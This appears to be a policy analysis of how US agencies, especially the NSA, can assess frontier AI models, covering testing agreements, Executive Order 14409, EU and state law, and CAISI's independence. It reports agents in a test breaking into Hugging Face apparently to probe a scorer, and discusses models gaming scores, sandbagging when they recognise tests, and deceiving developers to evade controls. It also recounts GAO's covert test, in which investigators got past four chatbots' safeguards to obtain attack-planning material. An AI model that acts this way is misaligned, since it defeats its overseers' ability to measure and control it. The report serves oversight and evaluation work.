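By May 2026 CAISI, as it was then called, had agreements with five companies. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The center had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also supplied versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

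This is much better access than the 2025 bills would have guaranteed the NSA. But each of the "40 evaluations" could have been anything from an afternoon with a standard benchmark to a month of work by specialists. The earlier agreements also did not provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The center published some reports anyway but has since stopped. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Congress began asking why in August. Outsiders can learn which companies cooperate but not what the newer tests found, though officials elsewhere in government may be able to request the results.

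### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had alarmed officials with its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Six months before the order, Congress had dropped the NSA's duty to assess what AI systems can do. The order gave part of that duty back to the agency, which would now carry it out by testing the systems.

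The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model reaches the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for this decision while a model is in development. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

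An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 days because companies could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a release. Thirty days is plenty of time to run a hacking test hundreds of times. It would be tight for building new tools to get the most out of an unfamiliar model, and far too short for most trials with novices.

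Sacks also wrote that the scheme was meant to apply "only to models that represent a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to incremental updates. The order itself, however, refers to a threshold. A company could improve its models a little every month and pass any fixed threshold within a year or two without making a step-change. Outsiders can't tell which rule the NSA applies, because the benchmark is classified.

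Secrecy makes the benchmark harder to game and should keep its questions out of training data. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants that it stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But outside experts can't look for mistakes in a test they have never seen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, also assess the standards.

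The order covers a much narrower range of dangers than the 2025 bills did. Its benchmark does not cover biology, persuasion or self-improvement. The 30-day window also depends on a planned release, so it might never apply to a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

### How far the order has been carried out

The government was vetting models before the process was ready. On 26 June OpenAI said it would limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, at the administration's request (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The same day, Anthropic announced that the government had allowed a limited release of Mythos 5.

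A White House official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the first industry briefing that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret more than a month later.

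At least one important model, OpenAI's Astra, has gone through a review. In August, OpenAI promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to test Astra's hacking ability before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Sam Altman later confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra and called the process productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. If the review took place between the August announcement and the start of the release, it took at most 27 days.

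The order is in operation, but the government seems not to have said publicly what it found, or whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. Because of the secrecy, the public can't check whether any of these problems has occurred or judge how well the order works.

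### A network attack in 32 steps

Running a model can show how often it succeeds at a specific task. The UK AI Security Institute has published results from a simulated network that an attacker can take over only by completing 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

No safety framework or staff interview could have supplied those numbers. An engineer might have said that Mythos was very good at hacking, and a system card might have reported high scores on short exercises, but neither would show whether the model could string 32 steps together. A long chain is much harder than its parts. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model that managed 90% of individual steps would finish the attack only about 3% of the time. To finish 30% of the time it would need about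 96% per step, and to finish 60% of the time about 98%. (Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can go back and correct a mistake, so these are only illustrations.)

The three successes in April showed that the model could do the task, despite the seven failures. The improvement in May is less certain. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out ahead by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance. Measuring how fast the model was improving would require more attempts.

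The result also doesn't establish how often Mythos would break into a real company. A simulation can omit the people who watch for intruders, and a real attacker who makes a mistake they notice may not get a second attempt. But the result is strong evidence for deciding how heavily to guard the weights, which was the decision that worried the 2025 bill's sponsors. An official could have justified strict protection in April on this result alone.

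### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

In 2024, GAO only interviewed developers about their safeguards. In spring 2026, at Senator Maggie Hassan's request, its investigators tried to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO released its report on 18 November.

According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four popular American platforms. Investigators randomly assigned two to a scenario about an explosive attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid. The report doesn't disclose which platform gave which answers, or how the investigators got around the safeguards.

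All four platforms resisted at some point, for example by refusing a request or removing information, but the investigators obtained usable material from all four in less than 12 hours. They then assembled plans from this material, outside sources and their own experience, and checked what they safely could through research, site visits and experts. GAO judged the plans "largely viable", although IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date that did not match any scheduled event.

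The companies' replies varied:

- Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.
- OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. It also put the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses to its newer Astra model, which it said generally refused more often and gave safer answers. Nobody outside OpenAI verified this.
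- Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI said it had strengthened Grok's safeguards since.

GAO tested both capability and safeguards, and its evidence about safeguards is much stronger than its evidence about capability. Four platforms had protections meant to stop such requests, and determined users got past all of them. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh as concluding that "these products are not fully in the control of the companies". That description is fair, at least for the versions available in the spring.

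The evidence about capability is harder to interpret, because the investigators were experienced and also used other sources. No second group worked from search engines alone, so nobody can tell how much of each plan depended on AI. GAO also conceded that it ran too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms. An agency could fix most of these problems by adding a control group and repeating each trial, but it would have to pay for many more hours of work.

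A developer that knows a government test is coming could strengthen its filters for the test, or send testers a model that differs slightly from the one customers use. GAO avoided this risk by testing covertly, using the products as an ordinary customer would, but this also meant it could not test unreleased models.

### Where tests fall short

A test shows what a model did for one team of testers, with the tools and time they had. A model may fail only because the testers elicited its capabilities poorly. A government team with 30 days is at a disadvantage against criminals or foreign intelligence services, who could work on a stolen model for years as tools improve.

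Models may also recognize that someone is testing them. In the OpenAI exercise that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, METR's August investigation found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. A model that reasons about scoring could look for shortcuts that inflate its score, or do worse on purpose if it expected a high score to bring restrictions. Deliberate underperformance is more dangerous for a security agency because it would make a capable model look harmless. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, but building a realistic copy of a bank's network takes a lot of work, and a clever model may still notice the lack of customer activity.

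Some tests are too easy for the newest models. METR needs some failures to estimate a model's time horizon, so when a model completes nearly every task, METR has to guess how far the horizon lies beyond its longest tasks. It warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Longer tasks take a lot of work to make, partly because people have to be timed doing them first. Timing five people on each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work.

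Testers can let a model carry out a complete attack on a simulated network without harming anyone, but in some fields they can't test the full task. No responsible tester would have a novice make a biological weapon, so testers have to use harmless exercises and infer the rest, as GAO did when it left some instructions untested for safety reasons. A score of 80% on those exercises might exaggerate the danger if they leave out the hardest part.

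For models that haven't been trained yet, testers can only extrapolate from past scores, and they can't predict a new training method or a chip shortage that way.

### What documents and interviews add to a test

Documents and interviews can reduce several of these problems. The most useful question for a tester is probably how the developer prepared the model. Training records can show whether the model has seen the test questions or thousands of similar ones, and whether the engineers removed the refusals from the version they sent or only turned off an outer filter. If the tester gets a much lower score than the company did, she knows that her elicitation was probably weak.

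Staff can help when test tasks are too short to show how a model handles long ones. An engineer may have watched the model work on a single project for a week, and the logs of that project would be evidence about long tasks, though less tidy than benchmark results. The model's written reasoning can sometimes show that it suspected it was being tested. But a model doesn't always write down what affects its answers, so it may have suspected a test even if its reasoning never mentions one.

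An agency that borrows too much from the developer may repeat the developer's mistakes. In the earlier invented example, a denial lowered the probability of a crossing from 30% to about 15%. The agency then runs its own test, which would miss a real crossing 20% of the time and clear 95% of the models that have not crossed. If the model passes and the test's errors are independent of the company's, the probability falls to about 4%. If the agency simply repeats the company's test with the company's tools, a pass could leave the probability near 15%. The agency should therefore try its own methods first and ask for the developer's afterwards.

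The table compares the methods on the four questions an assessor may need to answer. It assumes that the developer cooperates.

| Method | What can a released model do? | What can an unreleased model do? | What will models do in a year? | Would safeguards stop misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents | Good evidence from system cards and incident reports | Depends on what the developer discloses | Plans and predictions | Describes the safeguards, but rarely shows how well they hold |
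| Interviewing staff | Adds context to the scores | Good leads, which need checking against records | Useful if staff give dates and probabilities | Can reveal doubts and known failures |
| Convening panels | Helps interpret the scores | Very little if members have not seen the model | Useful as numerical forecasts, though past ones were often too low | Suggests ways around them to test |
| Visiting facilities | Almost nothing | Can reveal that a model exists | Growth in computing capacity | Shows protection against theft, but not whether filters work |
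| Deep-access assessment | Good evidence, mostly from the developer's data | Good evidence, if the data are complete | A forecast with wide uncertainty | Depends on whether the assessor sees those tests |
| Direct testing | Strong evidence of an ability, weaker evidence of its absence | The same, if the developer gives access | A trend line | Strong evidence if they fail, weaker evidence if they hold |

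## Legal powers, secrecy and the independence of the assessor

All of these methods work better when the developer cooperates, and in the United States a developer can usually decline. Neither the 2025 bills nor Section 6601, which Congress enacted in their place, gave the NSA a right to demand anything. A legal duty to answer would change what the agency could conclude from an answer or a refusal.

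### What a duty to answer changes

Federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to the NSA or any other federal agency about anything material, even when answering is voluntary, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. But the law doesn't generally require anyone to provide information. A developer with an alarming test result can decline an interview or hand over only its reassuring tests, provided it doesn't claim to have handed over everything.

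In the earlier invented example, when a developer said nothing about a test, the chance of a crossing was about 81% if developers hid only bad results. It was about 44% if they also withheld half of their good results to protect trade secrets. A duty to produce all results would remove trade secrecy as an excuse, so the chance after a refusal would again be about 81%. Refusals would also become rare if the penalty exceeded what a company could gain by refusing.

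Denials would become more reliable too, though perhaps only modestly. The example assumed a 40% chance that a developer would wrongly deny a crossing. Suppose 25 of those percentage points come from tests that miss the capability and 15 from deliberate concealment. A penalty that ended all concealment would lower the probability of a crossing after a denial from about 15% to about 10%. If better tests then cut the 25 points to five, the probability would fall to about 2%. An agency therefore gains more from a law that also lets it test the model or demand better tests than from one that only penalizes concealment.

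### The American reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. It required companies that were training, or planned to train, models with more than 10²⁶ operations to keep the government informed about their training plans, the protection of the model weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

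The duty covered planned training, so officials could have learned about a model before it existed. This is close to what the House bill's sponsors meant by "anticipate". The order did not let officials enter a building or run a model, although the underlying act allowed the government to inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Anyone who willfully failed to comply with the act risked up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer.

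In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. An agency that had planned its work around those reports would have had to start again with information that companies volunteered.

### Requests and evaluations under the EU AI Act

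The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers over companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, including American companies. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents developers must keep and any other information it needs to check that they comply with the act. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

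The Commission can fine a company that refuses, or that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. "Incomplete" covers omissions, and the Commission can fine a company for negligence as well as deliberate deception.

If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also use this power to investigate serious risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The developer then has to provide access to the model, which can include its source code. Neither article lets officials enter the developer's premises.

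Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent requests for information that month.

These powers would still leave a large gap for an agency like the NSA. They apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so they may not cover a model that only the developer's own staff use. Anthropic's three unreleased models might have been outside them during METR's study. The Commission also has to keep companies' trade secrets confidential, and the NSA has no right to see the Commission's files.

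### State laws and whistleblowers

California does require some information about unreleased models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

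They must also publish a safety framework and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. This makes a framework somewhat better evidence of what a company will do, although the company can rewrite it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that redacts a published document to protect trade secrets or security must keep the full version for five years, so an assessor can at least ask for a complete copy.

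The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception is fair to companies, but it lets a sincere company with poor tests wrongly deny such a risk without breaking the law.

California's duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. An incident that hurts nobody can count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack on Hugging Face met that description.

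New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

California also gives some protection to employees who want to warn officials. The act covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company can't retaliate or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

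This protection would help the NSA less in routine interviews. An engineer outside the risk team who notices an alarming ability may not qualify, and an employee who casually describes an unreleased model's test scores isn't reporting a specific danger. The act is more useful against deliberate concealment. If 20 people know about a hidden capability and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them will is about 18%. If each person's chance rises to 5%, the overall chance rises to about 64%, and a company that knows this may decide that hiding the capability isn't worth the risk.

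| | US duty of 2023 | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | California's act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 to January 2025 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| Who must answer | Companies training above 10²⁶ operations | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Nobody |
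| What they must produce | Training plans, protection of weights, test results | Technical documents and other information on request | Framework, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Nothing, though they can offer the model |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | None for declining |
| Entry or testing | Neither under the order | Testing, but no entry | Neither | Testing, if the developer agrees |

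### Goodwill or obligation

Defenders of the voluntary approach mostly worry about delay. David Sacks was among the advisers who warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. He later called the strong results of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, worrying and said the United States could lose its lead if there was too much bureaucracy, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which cites CNBC.

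Voluntary agreements can be quick. The American center's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), so it could begin testing their models about two years before the Commission could compel anyone.

They may also produce franker conversations. A company that could lose 3% of its turnover over an incomplete answer will have lawyers check every sentence, and they will probably remove an engineer's hunch about next month's model. A company may also share more if the agency first promises to protect its secrets. Executive Order 14409 therefore provides for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and precautions against insiders.

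Supporters of compulsion reply that the companies an agency most needs to hear from may be the least willing to talk. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* notes that the voluntary framework depends on goodwill, and that it is easy to imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of waiting for the government. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House, have jointly urged Congress to require outside audits of developers' safety claims. Buchanan also advises Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*, so he has an interest in the matter, though a company usually has little to gain from supporting an audit of itself.

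A common duty would also treat companies alike, whereas voluntary terms depend on who negotiates them. The center renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A week after the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, the details had disappeared from its website without explanation, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

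The best argument for compulsion is probably the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Their relationship collapsed after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic drop restrictions on how the military could use its models. Hickok quotes Hegseth's boast that his department, which includes the NSA, had "kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever." Under a voluntary scheme, Anthropic could have refused in response to show the NSA its models, and the agency would have lost access to some of the most capable systems in the country over an unrelated dispute.

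American officials have some coercive powers, but they have used them to stop access to models rather than to obtain information. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Access returned after weeks of negotiation. A White House official told CNBC that cooperation is voluntary and that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models, but a company that has seen its best models go offline may not feel free to refuse.

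This combination could be worse for an assessor than either a real duty to cooperate or real freedom to refuse. A developer may cooperate to stay on good terms with the government, but it also has more reason to play down a dangerous ability that could get its model blocked. In the earlier example, if fear of a block raised the chance of a false denial from 40% to 60%, a denial would lower the probability of a crossing to only about 21%, instead of 15%.

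A narrow reporting duty would address most of these problems. The law could require developers to report which models they have trained, which dangerous abilities they have tested for, the results, and any serious incidents. An agency would then at least know which models and tests to ask about. Interviews and visits could stay voluntary, since a frank explanation is hard to compel.

### What secrecy hides

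The NSA can learn more from a company's information than a civilian tester could, because it can combine that information with secret intelligence. For example, it may know that a foreign service has been attacking the developer's network, which makes protecting the weights more urgent. It could also ask a model to find software flaws that only the agency knows about. Finding one would be unusually good evidence of skill, because the model can't have read about it in training.

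But everyone outside the agency has to take its conclusion on trust. They rely on testimony from the officials who ran the classified test and observed the model, much as the NSA does when a company describes its own tests. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its misworded results because readers noticed the error, but very few people could notice a badly chosen threshold in a classified benchmark.

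The White House keeps its framework for voluntary reviews secret, as well as the benchmark. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that only participating companies would see it. Staff from some companies heard about the framework at meetings that day, and uninvited companies did not know what it contained. Executive Order 14409 does not specify whether to publish the framework.

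There is a good reason to keep the test tasks secret. A detailed hacking benchmark could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. This argument is much weaker for keeping rules secret about deadlines, the protection of companies' data, or how a developer can dispute a result. Semafor compares AI models with medicines and cars, which governments don't approve by secret methods, though its columnist suspected that there was not yet much of a process to hide.

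Secrecy could also make developers less willing to take part. Mingyan (Iris) Liu's memo proposes outside checks on the NSA's testing. In the fuller text in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), she explains that developers can't examine the benchmark or verify that the NSA applies it equally to their competitors, so some may decide that a review isn't worth the trouble. She says the NSA could delay a harmless model at great cost to its developer, or let a dangerous one through without safeguards, and that either mistake could go uncorrected.

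Under her plan, federally funded research centers with secure facilities would run the tests, keep full logs and report one of three verdicts: the model exceeds the threshold, it does not, or the result is "undetermined". The NSA's director would still make the final decision. The third verdict is a good idea, because testers who have to choose between yes and no may report a model as safe when they failed to elicit its full capabilities. Liu estimates the plan would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards.

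These centers are financially independent of AI companies but depend on the Pentagon, which sponsors them and also contains the NSA. They would therefore be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from the department. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summaries for Congress, gives GAO no role, and offers the public no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. The NSA could publish a yearly count of the models it had reviewed and designated without revealing hacking techniques, and GAO could check the rest in secret.

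Under the framework, the government and the developer also choose "trusted partners" to get early access to a new model, but Liu finds no published criteria for choosing them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' concern that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. This gives companies a commercial motive to please the officials who assess their models, which is another reason to worry about how candid the companies will be.

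### CAISSI's money, directors and masters

A civilian assessor can publish its findings, as CAISI used to do. But CAISI has recently had too little money and too many leadership changes to be a strong counterweight to the NSA.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what Britain's AI Security Institute gets. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and puts British funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million would pay for 25 specialists and leave nothing for running models. Liu's plan, which covers only cyber testing, would cost at least three times as much in its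 first year.

According to Transformer, many consider the center's technical staff among the best in Washington, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models. But the developers' published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and mention none found by the American center. The center may have shared its findings privately.

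Its independence has been in question for most of 2026:

- In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.
- In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the center to stop publishing assessments of models while the government carried out the new executive order, according to the Wall Street Journal report.
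- Burns's replacement resigned after a few months. In November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.
- In October, a White House official said that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.
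- On 8 November, Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report to one of its offices informally. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously.

The center still publishes some work, such as its November draft guide on measuring uplift, but it no longer tells the public how particular models performed. An outsider would need that information to check a claim about those models.

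Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Pressure could also go the other way, since Cairncross wants security to count for more in judging models, and an official who wanted to justify blocking a model might prefer an alarming test result. Nobody has produced evidence that the White House changed a finding, but an informal reporting line would make it harder to find out whether it had.

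The favorable reading of the move is that the center needs to be closer to decision-makers, because an independent assessor is of little use in an emergency if they ignore it. In June, the center apparently tested Anthropic's model days before export controls took the model offline, and the center's head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. The White House official quoted by The Information blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the move would fix it. The move might also bring the center more money.

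The center could be both influential and independent if its scientists recorded their findings before anyone at the White House saw them, and if the law protected their right to publish an unclassified version. Meanwhile, an NSA official who relies on CAISSI's tests should ask for the logs as well as the summary, in case somebody has softened the summary.

Congress has considered making the center's legal status and funding more secure. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million and have the center license private auditors. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its advice. Transformer expected the larger bill to stall because it would override state AI laws more broadly than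 most Democrats would accept.

### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, create teams to run those controls, and work with outside auditors. They also promised an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it gives the government no legal power to enforce the companies' promises.

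CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on some dates. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process to ensure that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

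The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord therefore adds Meta and Nvidia, which were not among the five companies with testing agreements announced by May. But the reported terms don't oblige anyone to give the government documents, interviews or models. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

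The accord is valuable to an agency mainly because it should produce new people to interview and new records to request. An auditor who has spent months checking a company's controls could tell the NSA a great deal in an afternoon if her contract allowed it. But the company will choose and pay her, and can presumably replace her. An official should therefore ask to see the contract as well as the audit. The official should also find out whether the auditor chose her own tests, which requests the company refused, and whether she can report a problem to the government without the company's permission.
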